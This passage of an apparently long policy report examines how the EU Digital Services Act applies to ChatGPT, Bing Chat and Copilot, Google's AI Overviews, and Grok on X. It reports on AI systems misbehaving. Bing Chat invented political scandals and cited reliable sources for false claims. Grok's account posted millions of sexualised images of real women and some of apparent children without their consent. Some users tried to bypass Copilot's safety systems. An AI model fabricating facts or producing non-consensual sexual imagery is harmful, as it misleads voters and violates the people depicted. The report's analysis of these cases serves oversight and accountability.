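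The word "evaluate" in the GDPR's definition of profiling can help distinguish profiling from following instructions. When a user says she is vegetarian and asks for recipes, ChatGPT follows an instruction without evaluating her. If it inferred that she was poor from her spelling and the worries she expressed, and chose different sources as a result, it would be evaluating her. This distinction is hard to apply because the model receives the whole conversation as one input and does not keep instructions separate from inferences.

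OpenAI could separate them at the search step. The model would turn the latest message into a complete question. For example, "and on Sunday?" would become a question about Sunday trains to Turin. The software would then select pages using that question alone, so two people who asked the same thing would get the same sources, and outsiders could check that they did. The wording of the answer would still reflect the rest of the conversation, but Article 38 concerns what a service recommends, not its writing style.

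OpenAI may still offer only the option to turn memory off, and a regulator could accept that as a first step. Users would have to find the setting, because Article 38 requires the option but doesn't require it to be the default. OpenAI also has a commercial reason not to promote temporary chats, which carry no advertisements, according to PPC Land.

### Advertisements and "context hints"

Advertisements began to appear below ChatGPT's answers in 31 European countries on 24 August, a launch OpenAI announced in *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026). Advertisers in Europe could buy them directly from 31 August, the day of the designation. That same day, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put the advertising business's annualised revenue at $1 billion worldwide.

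Advertisers can give OpenAI "context hints", short descriptions of when a product might be relevant to a conversation. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that the system considers these hints along with the conversation, the ad's text and the page it links to. It then runs an auction in which relevance affects who wins. In a simple auction of this kind, which multiplies each bid by its relevance score, a €3 bid with a score of 0.8 (2.4) beats a €4 bid with a score of 0.5 (2.0). An advertiser can therefore win with a lower bid if its hint raises its score.

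Article 39 requires OpenAI to publish a searchable archive showing each advertisement's content, who paid for it, when it ran and how many people it reached. If an advertisement was aimed at "particular groups of recipients", the archive must also give the main parameters used to select or exclude them. The archive must not contain users' personal data. The DSA does not yet apply in Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, so the duty covers fewer countries than OpenAI's advertising does.

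Olaizola Rosenblat wants OpenAI to publish the hints for each advertisement, because they would show whether a company had asked for its ads to reach people describing their symptoms or marriages. She expects OpenAI to object that hints describe conversations, while the law refers to groups of people. OpenAI's *Create Ad Groups for ChatGPT Ads* supports that objection, telling advertisers that hints are not "targeting rules" and do not guarantee delivery to particular audiences.

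The same help page also weakens the objection. Its instructions to advertisers include describing "who it helps", and it recommends a phrase about running shoes "for beginners training for their first 5K", which identifies a group of people. The test in Article 39 is whether the advertiser intended to reach a particular group, so it does not matter that OpenAI cannot guarantee delivery. A hint such as "delayed trains" describes only a subject and might fall outside the rule. Publishing every hint would be simpler than sorting them and would reveal nothing about any user.

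Olaizola Rosenblat suggests that the Commission issue guidelines on what counts as a parameter. Article 39(3) allows guidelines on the "structure, organisation and functionalities" of the archives, which does not clearly cover that question, and OpenAI could challenge the guidelines in court. The fine against X shows that the Commission takes the archives seriously.

Even a complete archive would not show whether OpenAI keeps advertisements away from conversations about health, mental health and politics, as it says it does. Published hints could show that an advertiser had tried to reach people with depression, but only data about where advertisements ran would show whether OpenAI's filter had stopped the advertisement from appearing.

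### What researchers can ask for

Article 40 gives researchers two routes to data. One, Article 40(12), lets them, including those at non-profit organisations, use data that is publicly accessible on a service's interface. This is useful on a social network, where most posts are public, but ChatGPT's conversations are private. Researchers can ask ChatGPT their own questions to see how it answers, but they can't see what other people ask or how they react.

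Article 40(4) matters more for an assistant. It lets researchers vetted by a regulator use non-public data to study systemic risks or the measures against them. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge. Liesenfeld writes in *The Legal Significance of Independent Research based on Article 40 DSA* that the purpose is to produce evidence about possible threats to society and democracy.

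The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) gives examples of what researchers can request, including records of what individual users saw, tests of new features and changes to moderation systems. At OpenAI, that could include the results of an experiment comparing more flattering replies with plainer ones, or figures on how often people click on a cited news site. AlgorithmWatch, a German research and advocacy group, has asked Google how many people still visit websites after reading an AI Overview. OpenAI must publish a catalogue of available data, but researchers may also request data that is not in it.

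Ireland's regulator will decide on requests for ChatGPT data, and the procedure is slow. The regulator has 80 working days to decide whether to send a request to OpenAI. OpenAI can then ask for changes because it does not have the data, or because access would create serious security problems or expose trade secrets. If the company asks for mediation and the regulator agrees, the deadlines add up to almost eight months. Under the European Commission's rules, commercial considerations do not automatically justify a refusal, but they can justify stricter conditions.

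Germany's early experience was discouraging. By the end of 2025 its regulator had received eight applications for researcher access, and the applicants had withdrawn six of them, according to PPC Land. The detailed rules had appeared only that October, so these figures mostly reflect how new the procedure was and are weak evidence of how it will work in the long run.

Helberger raised with Jahangir the question of whether Article 40 could extend to training data or model weights (the neural network's numerical parameters) if researchers needed them to identify a risk. The article does not rule this out, since it refers to "data" without restricting the kind, and the Commission's list contains only examples. But a request must be necessary and proportionate. A researcher investigating why ChatGPT does badly on Lithuanian elections could reasonably ask how much Lithuanian text OpenAI used and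 where it came from, but would hardly need a copy of all the training data.

The case for giving researchers the model's weights is weaker, because a leak could not be undone and OpenAI could plausibly argue that sharing them is a serious security risk. The regulator could instead have researchers run their tests in a secure environment. The Commission's rules require such an environment to provide enough computing power for the project, which would be important for work on a large model. Researchers could examine how the model behaves, and possibly how it works inside, without receiving a copy of it.

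Privacy rules limit access to chats but do not prevent it. Applicants must explain the legal basis for using personal data and the risks to the people concerned, and the regulator can require a secure environment for the data. The delegated regulation also gives OpenAI a legal basis under the GDPR for sharing requested data, even sensitive data. A team could use this route to check OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning. It could run its own classification software on a sample of chats inside OpenAI's systems, export only the totals, and see whether a different definition changed the result. Deleted chats would be missing. OpenAI might also refuse to share data on conversations that did not involve a search, because it is disputed whether the DSA covers them.

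### Who audits ChatGPT, and against what

OpenAI will choose and pay its own auditor. Article 37 tries to protect the auditor's independence by excluding firms that sold the company related services in the previous 12 months, limiting a firm to ten consecutive years and forbidding fees that depend on the outcome. The auditor checks whether the company has met the DSA's due diligence duties and any voluntary codes it has signed, and must give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion is not "positive", the company has a month to say how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or why it will not.

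EY's audit report on YouTube, prepared for Google's Irish company, takes more than 120 pages to describe its tests and its conclusions on each duty. But a long report doesn't settle what standard the auditor should apply. An auditor can check fairly mechanically whether an advertising archive contains the required fields, but deciding whether OpenAI has "diligently" assessed how ChatGPT's replies affect users' mental health takes expert judgment, and there is no agreed method for it.

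The accounting firm KPMG compared audits and found that the rules on content moderation drew the most negative opinions, especially those on complaints, priority reports from expert bodies and the suspension of repeat offenders (Articles 20, 22 and 23). Those three articles do not apply to ChatGPT's search function. KPMG also found that requests for information under the DSA concentrated on risk assessment and mitigation. ChatGPT's auditor will therefore check fewer of the concrete duties on which companies most often fail, and a larger share of its work will cover the vaguer duties that regulators ask about most.

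Auditors have criticised risk assessments before. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) responds to their recommendations on several duties, including both main paragraphs of Article 34. These recommendations may not concern Search, because Google's Irish company runs several designated services.

### Costs and slower launches

Two published estimates of the cost of compliance are far apart. Schaal and colleagues quote $150 million from the research centre of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, and €260 million a year for a single large platform from the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. The CCIA lobbies against such rules, so it has an interest in high figures, but the higher figure comes from the foundation, which is a major shareholder in Bertelsmann, a media group that competes with online platforms for advertising.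 Neither estimate is for an AI assistant. OpenAI's costs are probably lower than a social network's because it has no large staff reviewing public posts, but it will have to develop tests that do not yet exist.

The Commission's supervisory fee is small by comparison. Because the fee's cap depends on net income, OpenAI would pay nothing after a loss-making year.

Laureline Lemoine told Jahangir that companies that do not plan for compliance might launch new features more slowly in Europe. There is some evidence of such delays. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) reports that Google's AI Overviews were available in only a few member states in early 2025 and in all except France by October. It attributes the delay to regulation but does not separate the effect of the DSA from that of competition, copyright or data protection law. OpenAI introduced advertisements in the EU six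 months after the United States, before any of the top tier's duties applied to ChatGPT.

Some delay is also deliberate, because assessing a feature before launch takes time. The delay does more harm if the feature would have helped people, and it is worthwhile only if the assessment leads to changes. Outsiders can seldom tell from published reports whether it did.

Schaal and colleagues also consider the harm to competition, citing findings that market concentration rose by 17% after the GDPR took effect and that small technology firms lost a larger share of their profits than large ones. The GDPR applies to companies of every size, but the DSA's heaviest duties apply only to the largest services, so the comparison probably overstates the DSA's danger to start-ups. They also argue that compliance earns companies a "trust premium" with customers and investors, but they give much weaker evidence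 for this than for the costs.

### How quickly the Commission acts

The marketplace Temu is the best guide to how long enforcement takes, because the Commission fined it for a poor risk assessment. According to PPC Land, the Commission designated Temu on 31 May 2024, opened proceedings five months later, issued preliminary findings on 28 July 2025 and imposed the €200 million fine on 28 May 2026. The fine came almost two years after designation and 19 months after proceedings opened. Schaal and colleagues say investigations typically take 18 to 24 months. The Commission fined AliExpress, one of the first services it designated, more than three years after designating it.

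If the case took as long as Temu's, a fine for a poor risk assessment of ChatGPT would come in the second half of 2028. By then OpenAI would probably have replaced the assessed model several times. The case would also be harder to prove than Temu's. Inspectors can buy a toy from a marketplace and test whether it is safe, but ChatGPT can give two people different answers to the same question, and harm may develop over months of private conversation.

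The Commission's closest precedent for such harm is its unfinished case against Meta. On 10 July 2026 it issued preliminary findings against the company over addictive design on Instagram and Facebook. Because these findings concern how Meta built its services and not illegal content, the final decision should show how much evidence the Commission needs to prove harm to users' well-being.

The Commission can move much faster when a company skips a risk assessment. In April 2024 it opened proceedings against TikTok for launching TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos, in France and Spain without first assessing the risks. The Commission threatened to suspend the rewards, and TikTok withdrew them within days. In August the Commission made TikTok's promise not to bring them back legally binding. OpenAI could face the same action if it launched a companion feature or personalised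 advertising in the EU without an assessment, because the Commission would only have to show that the document did not exist.

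## Assistants inside Bing and Google Search

Microsoft added an assistant to its Bing search engine in February 2023, and the Commission designated Bing a very large online search engine two months later. The designation covered the assistant, then called Bing Chat, because a designated company must assess the risks of its whole service, so nobody had to decide whether the assistant was a search engine in its own right. The DSA's rules for very large search engines applied to Google's generated summaries in the same way when Google introduced them in the EU in 2025. Regulators and researchers have therefore had longer to examine generated answers in these two search engines than in ChatGPT.

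### Bing Chat and the elections of October 2023

Bing Chat combined OpenAI's GPT-4 with Bing's index of the web. It turned a question into a search, extracted passages from the pages it found and wrote an answer with links. *Generative AI and elections* (2023), by AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms, is the most detailed study of Bing Chat. It covers the Swiss federal election and the state elections in Bavaria and Hesse.

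Political scientists and journalists helped the two groups write questions that a voter might type, for example about candidates, polls and voting procedures. The groups used automated browsers to ask Bing Chat the questions from Swiss and German internet addresses, with no search history. Bing's defences against automated access cut the list from 3,515 questions to 867, but the groups asked many of these repeatedly and collected 5,759 answers between 21 August and 2 October. Thirteen people classified 1,374 of the answers.

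Of those answers, 420 (31%) contained a factual error, 538 (39%) were evasive and 416 (30%) were accurate. Bing Chat gave wrong election dates and invented scandals. In Hesse it often named Volker Bouffier as the conservatives' lead candidate, more than a year after he had retired from politics. The groups asked 13 times in German who was standing in Hesse, and Bing Chat answered correctly about a fifth of the time. Its answers could be right one day and wrong a week later. Answers in English were accurate 52% of the time, against 28% in German and 19% in French, though none of the three elections took place in an English-speaking country.

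These rates do not measure how often real voters received a wrong answer, because the researchers chose the questions. A long answer with a single mistake counted as an error, and the evasive group included answers that merely carried a warning that the information might be incomplete. In most cases only one person classified an answer. Even so, many of the errors concerned dates and lists of candidates that were easy to check.

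Bing Chat also cited reliable sources for false statements. It often cited the Swiss public broadcaster SRF in wrong answers, even though SRF had reported correctly. Readers who trust SRF would have had less reason to check those answers.

AlgorithmWatch sent Microsoft some of the questions before the elections, and the company said it had corrected several answers. The groups then repeated those questions and added 14 that Microsoft had not seen. Poll figures had improved, but Bing Chat still struggled to match Swiss candidates with their cantons. When the researchers asked three times why a politician faced corruption allegations, it twice made up a story. Microsoft also advised people to choose the more restrictive "Precise" setting for sensitive topics but left "Balanced" as the default.

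The error rates are for a 2023 product, and today's models are far more capable. The retest is still relevant because it shows how a company can correct the examples critics report without fixing the fault that caused them.

### The Commission's questions to Microsoft

Article 34 of the DSA already required Microsoft to assess risks to elections. According to AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, Microsoft's first transparency report on Bing, published in November 2023, mentioned Bing Chat once and did not explain how the company would deal with those risks.

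On 14 March 2024 the Commission sent questions about generative AI to Bing, Google Search, Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube and X. The services had to answer those about elections by 5 April and the rest by 26 April, according to Pinsent Masons' *Gen-AI risk management under Digital Services Act scrutiny*. Later in March the Commission issued guidelines on protecting elections, which treat generative AI as a risk. They recommend that the largest services base generated election information on reliable sources, such as electoral authorities, as far as possible, make sure that citations do not misrepresent the pages they refer to, and warn users that answers may contain errors. Bing Chat's use of SRF would not have met the recommendation on citations. The guidelines are not binding, but they indicate what the Commission expects under Article 35.

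Microsoft's reply to the March questions did not satisfy the Commission, which on 17 May ordered the company to hand over internal documents and data by 27 May (European Commission, *Commission compels Microsoft to provide information under the Digital Services Act*, 2024). The Commission said it suspected that Bing had breached the DSA over false answers, deepfakes and the automated manipulation of services that could mislead voters. If Microsoft missed the deadline, the Commission could impose fines and daily penalties.

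The order was an investigative step, and the Commission said it would decide what to do after reading the reply. By the end of August 2026 it had not fined Microsoft under the DSA. Microsoft may still have changed its products in response to the questions, but no published document shows whether it did.

### Copilot leaves Bing

Microsoft renamed Bing Chat "Copilot" in late 2023 and for a time offered it as a feature of the search engine, "Copilot in Bing". On 1 October 2024 it launched Microsoft Copilot as a separate consumer service for conversations, while Bing kept generated answers as an "enhanced search experience". Microsoft (2025) describes the change in a footnote to its DSA transparency report for Bing, which includes Copilot data only up to 30 September.

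When Microsoft separated Copilot from Bing, it moved most Copilot conversations out of the top regulatory tier without asking a regulator. Before the separation, someone who asked Copilot in Bing about an election was using a designated search engine, and Microsoft had to assess the risk. The separate Copilot is not on the Commission's list. Microsoft does not say why it separated the products, but it had commercial reasons to want an assistant that people could use without Bing.

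The same report shows that transparency rules written for platforms fit assistants poorly. Microsoft argues that its generative features do not generally carry out "content moderation" as the DSA defines it, because users do not supply the output. It still lists 24 temporary and 8 permanent restrictions on users of Copilot in Bing between July and September 2024, all for attempts to bypass safety systems. Bing had about 129 million monthly users in the EU in the second half of 2024. The DSA does not require Microsoft to report how many answers were wrong, so a fully compliant report can leave out the problem that AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics had found.

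### AI Overviews and AI Mode

Google, by contrast, has put more of its assistant into search. Alongside AI Overviews, its summaries above the list of links, it added AI Mode, a conversational part of Google Search that splits a question into several searches and combines the results in one answer. The features launched in France on 22 July 2026, long after their launch in most of the EU, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*, reports that Google combined the two into a single AI search experience in May 2026.

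AI Mode is close to a standalone assistant, but the DSA covers it because it is part of Google Search, so the arguments about ChatGPT's chat function don't arise. Even a conversation in AI Mode that no longer involves anything on the web takes place inside a designated service. The same conversation in Google's separate Gemini app would fall outside the DSA's top tier.

Google said it would not show AI Overviews for news or politics. But when AlgorithmWatch ran searches about the German government in September 2025, it easily got them, and several wrongly listed Olaf Scholz as chancellor, though he had left office in May. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* reports that later searches on politics produced fewer summaries, but the group cannot say whether Google was responding to its complaint or had changed the system for another reason.

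### How assistants handle the news

One answer naming the wrong chancellor is little evidence of how often such errors occur. In October 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, published the largest test of news answers, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers to questions about the news, given in 14 languages by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

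The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, with missing, misleading or incorrect attributions seriously affecting 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems, such as outdated facts, appeared in 20%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing. The test partly repeated one that the BBC had run on its own journalism and published in February 2025. On the BBC's questions, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% between the two tests.

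Broadcasters have an interest in the result, since assistants compete with them for audiences, and "significant problem" is a matter of judgment. They tested the free consumer versions, which change every few months. Given the fall from 51% to 37%, figures from mid-2025 probably overstate how often assistants fail now.

The study tested four standalone assistants, not AI Overviews. In 2025 none of the four was in the DSA's top tier, so their makers had no duty to examine how such errors might affect public debate, while Google had that duty for a summary of the same news on its search page.

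By contrast, the likelihood that chatbots would repeat false information rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later, according to NewsGuard figures reported by the European Parliamentary Research Service. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asks chatbots about false claims already in circulation. It also found that the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero over the same year. Companies had connected their assistants to the web and loosened their refusals, so the assistants gave more correct answers and more false ones. Bing Chat's evasive answers, 39% of its total in 2023, reflected the same trade-off between declining to answer and risking a false answer.

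AlgorithmWatch met another difficulty when it tested assistants again before later German state elections. In a reply included in AlgorithmWatch's *In the run-up to the German federal state elections*, Google objected that the group had sent its questions through a programming interface and that the answers could not be reproduced in the Gemini app, where Gemini blocked election questions as intended. A company can add such a block to its app without changing the model. Since the DSA regulates services, a test through the programming interface may miss safeguards that a regulator would want to judge.

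### Publishers' visitors and media pluralism

Publishers' main complaint is that they lose visitors to the summaries, whether or not the summaries are accurate. In September 2025 an alliance of German media companies, trade associations and non-governmental organisations complained about AI Overviews to the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator for the DSA. The alliance, which included AlgorithmWatch, called the feature a "Traffic Killer". Brooker (2025), in *German media groups file complaint against Google AI Overviews*, reports its claim that the feature breaches key provisions of the DSA.

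The best evidence on individual behaviour is a 2025 finding by Chapekis and Lieb of the Pew Research Center, which Lorente and Gardhouse cite. Chapekis and Lieb analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to search pages with a summary and in 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. Summaries may not have caused the whole difference, because Google shows them more often for some kinds of question than for others, and someone who asks how many grams are in an ounce, for example, may never have wanted to visit a website.

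According to Reuters Institute figures cited by Schaal and colleagues, traffic from Google to publishers has fallen by 33% worldwide, and publishers expect search traffic to fall by 43% over the next three years. The institute is a journalism research centre at Oxford. Changes other than AI Overviews, such as people getting news from video apps, may have contributed to the 33% fall. The 43% figure is a forecast by people whose businesses are at stake. Google said in August 2025 that the total number of clicks it sends to websites had stayed roughly stable over the previous year. Both the reported fall and Google's statement could be accurate if news sites lost visitors while other sites, such as forums, gained them.

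Article 34(1)(b) of the DSA covers media pluralism, which a fall in traffic does not always reduce. A large newspaper that loses a third of its visitors from Google may survive on subscriptions, but a local site that depends on advertising may close and leave a town with one source of news. To show a risk to pluralism, a regulator would need to know which publishers lose readers and what happens to those publishers afterwards.

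Schaal and colleagues point out that the DSA cannot make Google pay publishers, which is a matter for copyright law. But it can require Google to consider how its summaries affect publishers and to reduce the harm, for example by showing more prominent links or no longer displaying summaries for local news.

### Google's assessment and the data behind it

According to Ferrari, the Commission said in August 2025 that it was reviewing AI Overviews, for which Google had submitted a risk assessment before the EU launch. In October AlgorithmWatch complained that the details of Google's assessment were still "mysterious".

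Google published its annual assessment that December, earlier than the law required. *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2025* (2025) covers 42 possible harms, and Google concluded that its measures address the highest risks. Among its general findings, Google warns that widely available generative AI tools make it easier to create large volumes of content, which affects fraud, misleading information and child sexual abuse material. This warning is about what other people might do with AI, while the publishers and AlgorithmWatch are worried about text that Google itself produces and places above publishers' links.

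In the first week of the new researcher access rules, AlgorithmWatch requested data on how many people still visit websites. The data would allow an independent test of Google's conclusions, and would improve on Pew's data because it would cover Google's actual users in Europe. It would not show whether any publisher had closed because it lost visitors.

Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote in September 2026 that AlgorithmWatch was "already using" its researcher access for this purpose. AlgorithmWatch had applied for data, but *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that researchers had filed almost 50 requests under the DSA by May 2026 and none had yet obtained data. AlgorithmWatch first applied in February 2024, with a request about chatbots and the European elections. The detailed rules arrived 20 months later, after the elections.

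### The Commission turns to competition law

The Commission supervises Google's compliance with the top-tier duties, so a national regulator that receives a complaint about them can do little except refer it to the Commission. A social media thread, *Google's AI Overview DSA Liability*, relays an MLex report that the Italian regulator investigated a complaint about AI Overviews and media pluralism and referred it under Article 65. A regulator needs only a reason to suspect a breach to make a referral, so this one is weaker than a finding that Google broke the law.

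By early December 2026 the Commission had announced no DSA decision on AI Overviews. It opened its formal investigation into the feature in December 2025 under competition law. Loyens & Loeff's *Formal investigation and alleged anti-competitive practices* explains that the Commission is concerned that Google may have used publishers' content for AI Overviews and AI Mode without appropriate payment, and that publishers could not refuse without losing their place in Google Search. Law Society Gazette's *EU to probe Google’s use of content for AI* quotes the competition commissioner, Teresa Ribera, giving a reason that could also fit the DSA, though: "A free and democratic society depends on diverse media".

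Competition law suits the publishers' grievance in some ways, because it can lead to fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, against 6% under the DSA, and to binding changes in how Google treats them. But it applies here only if Google abused a dominant position, and an assistant with a small market share could take visitors from publishers without breaking it.

In June 2026, Google let publishers worldwide opt out of its AI search features without affecting their ordinary rankings, on the same day that the United Kingdom ordered it to offer such a choice. The Commission then sent publishers a questionnaire, due on 28 August, asking whether they would use the opt-out. According to Stanciuc, publishers face a dilemma because staying in lets Google use their reporting to answer readers' questions, but leaving may remove them from the part of the page that people see first.

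Five French organisations also filed a complaint in October 2026. Rijo notes that their public statement contains no traffic figures and that the complaint is unpublished, so its evidence is hard to judge. The Commission fined Google €460 million under the Digital Markets Act over nine of its search services, but Rijo (2026) reports in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* that the findings did not cover AI Overviews.

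### The same answer inside and outside search

Suppose a voter in Hesse asks who is standing in the next state election. The DSA's heaviest duties apply to some of the products that could answer and not to others:

| Where the voter asks | Position under the top tier |
|---|---|
| Copilot in Bing, until 30 September 2024 | Covered as part of Bing |
| Microsoft Copilot, since 1 October 2024 | Not designated |
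| Generated answers in Bing search | Covered as part of Bing |
| AI Overviews and AI Mode | Covered as part of Google Search |
| Gemini app | Not designated |
| ChatGPT search | Designated on 31 August 2026, with duties from January 2027 |

A wrong list of candidates could mislead the voter equally in every row. Large companies can also choose which row their product falls in, as Microsoft did when it separated Copilot from Bing. One reason to treat the products differently is that people see AI Overviews without asking for them, but this does not apply to AI Mode, which people open deliberately, much as they open ChatGPT.

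In July 2026, Germany's media authorities decided that German media law covers both Google's AI Overviews, which appear inside a search engine, and Perplexity, a standalone assistant built around web search. They treated the answers as the companies' own content, outside the DSA's protection from liability, according to The Decoder's *Germany puts Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity under media law*. A Munich court had reached a similar view and held Google liable for false claims in generated text. Google says it will appeal that ruling.

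That reasoning does not change Google's duty to assess risks, but it raises the question of who should supervise AI Overviews. Google disputed the German authorities' jurisdiction when they opened the case, and heise online's *AI Overviews* reports that Google named the Commission and the Irish data protection authority as the bodies to contact. Perplexity cannot make the same argument about Commission supervision, because the Commission has not designated it as a very large online platform or search engine.

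## Grok on X

Grok is a family of models developed by Elon Musk's company xAI. The name also refers to the app and website where people use those models in private, and to a set of features in X, the social network that Musk also controls. X has had these features since 2024, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). X users can generate text and images with Grok and read context that it adds to posts. They can also ask questions of Grok's public account on X, which replies in posts that other people can see.

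The Commission designated X as a very large online platform in April 2023, before X added Grok. The Commission could therefore examine Grok without first classifying it, as with Bing Chat.

### The images of December and January

According to The Independent, X introduced a feature on 29 December 2025 that let users alter photos of real people. Many users asked Grok to undress women or put them in sexual poses, and some did the same with photos of children. Grok's account posted the results publicly, without the consent of the people in the photos.

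Requests surged on 31 December, when Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. In the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account in the nine days to 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. They ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, one to find pictures of women and one to find sexual pictures, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

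The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, classified 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualised, which would mean about 3 million of the roughly 4.6 million images it sampled from. Its figure is higher at least partly because it counted men and children as well as women. It also counted anyone in underwear or swimwear. CCDH has been in a legal dispute with Musk since 2023, but a separate study, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), reports a broadly similar result, with people in minimal clothing in 53% of more than 20,000 images. None of the three studies measured how many images were illegal.

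The figure for children is the least certain. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of apparent children in its sample and scaled this up to more than 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* notes that the classification was AI-assisted. For its *Flash Report*, AI Forensics checked by hand the 2% of images that software had judged to show people aged 18 or younger, and identified 30 of young women or girls in minimal clothing. These made up about 0.15% of its sample, compared with 0.5% of CCDH's. AI Forensics published its results on 5 January, so its sample covers earlier days, but its lower rate applied to 4.6 million images would still give about 7,000.

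On 8 January, X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users, who could still use it to undress people in images (Futurism, 2026). About a week later, X said it would no longer let anyone ask the account for images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that the account then mostly ignored such requests, but the restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still generate sexual content in private.

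### What the Commission is investigating

The Commission condemned the images on 5 January. Three days later it ordered X to keep all internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026, extending a 2025 order about algorithms and illegal content, according to GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents*. The Brussels Times' *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok* calls this a preventive measure, since the Commission had not yet opened an investigation.

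On 26 January 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation into X's use of Grok. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes two suspected failures. X may not have properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features to its platform, including illegal content, gender-based violence and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. It also may not have sent the Commission a separate risk assessment before launching features with a critical impact on its risks. The Commission wrote that the risks "seem to have materialised", but opening an investigation is not a finding that X broke the law.

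X's own reports give some support to the suspicion. Suzanne Vergnolle, who is preparing a study of the case, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentions Grok (*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026). One calls child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but classes its dissemination as a "low risk item". Their discussion of protecting minors mostly covers age checks and controls on minors' access to X, which do little for a child whose photo somebody else uploads.

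The annual reports do not show whether X sent the Commission a separate assessment of Grok. X could also argue that photo editing needed no new assessment because it merely extended the image features X had offered since 2024. It would be harder for X to argue that the danger was unforeseeable, because the Commission had asked it about the risks of AI-generated content in March 2024 and X had replied that April.

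In the same announcement, the Commission extended its December 2023 investigation into how X manages the risks of its recommender systems. According to PPC Land, it will now also examine X's switch to a recommender based on Grok. Grok's technology helps choose the posts users see, even if they never talk to the assistant. A recommender is clearly part of X's service, so the Commission does not face the argument about "related systems" that arises with ChatGPT's chat function.

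### The €120 million fine

The Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, just over three weeks before the editing feature appeared. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) lists three breaches, none of which involved Grok: a paid blue checkmark that misled users, an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers' access to public data.

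The fine and the Grok investigation nevertheless share a history. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), the Commission opened four case files on X in December 2023, and the fine settled three of them. The March 2024 questions about generative AI belong to the fourth file, DSA.100100. X had also submitted its first risk assessment 17 days after the August 2023 deadline.

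The decision could affect who pays any fine over Grok, because the Commission counted X.AI Holdings, the parent company of both X and xAI since March 2025, as part of the provider of X. The DSA's cap on fines depends on the provider's turnover, so counting more companies as the provider can raise the cap. X.AI Holdings is challenging this reading in court and also argues that the Commission never addressed a designation decision to it, according to the Official Journal of the European Union. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the US Justice Department applied in September to support X's side. Whatever the outcome, X's Irish company would still owe the duties that the Commission is investigating. The designation would not extend to Grok's app either way, because the Commission designates services, not companies.

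In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to fix faults in its advertising archive and researcher access. X has six months to carry it out, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The European Board for Digital Services had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures. Under the plan, eligible researchers will get free access to public data, and X's terms will no longer forbid them to collect it automatically. This should make estimates like those from January easier to produce and check, since Conger and colleagues had to rely on an analytics company for the number of images Grok had posted.

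### Ten months without findings

By early December 2026 the Commission had issued neither preliminary findings nor a decision on Grok. PPC Land's timeline of DSA enforcement, published at the end of August, lists no step in the case after its opening, and Vergnolle still described the investigation as open on 3 December. That day the Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements, in proceedings it had opened in April 2024 (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

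X would have the same rights as Meta after preliminary findings. It could examine the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission would consult the Board before deciding. In the case that led to the €120 million fine, the Commission took about seven months to reach preliminary findings and almost 17 more to reach a decision. If it issued preliminary findings on Grok in January 2027 and again took almost 17 months to decide, the decision would come in mid-2028.

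Article 70 of the DSA lets the Commission act sooner by ordering interim measures in urgent cases where users face a risk of serious damage, but it has announced none for Grok. X had tightened its restrictions 12 days before the investigation opened, which weakened the case for urgency on X itself. The order to keep documents expires at the end of 2026, so the Commission will have to extend it if it still needs them preserved.

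Recent cases suggest what the Commission will look for in X's risk assessments. Sarah K (2026) reports in the CCDH article *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* that the Commission called Meta's assessment of risks to children under 13 "incomplete and arbitrary" because it neglected outside evidence. The Commission also faulted the marketplace Temu for relying on general information about online shopping instead of examining its own service. An assessment of X that leaves out Grok seems open to the same criticism as Temu's.

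### Other regulators and courts

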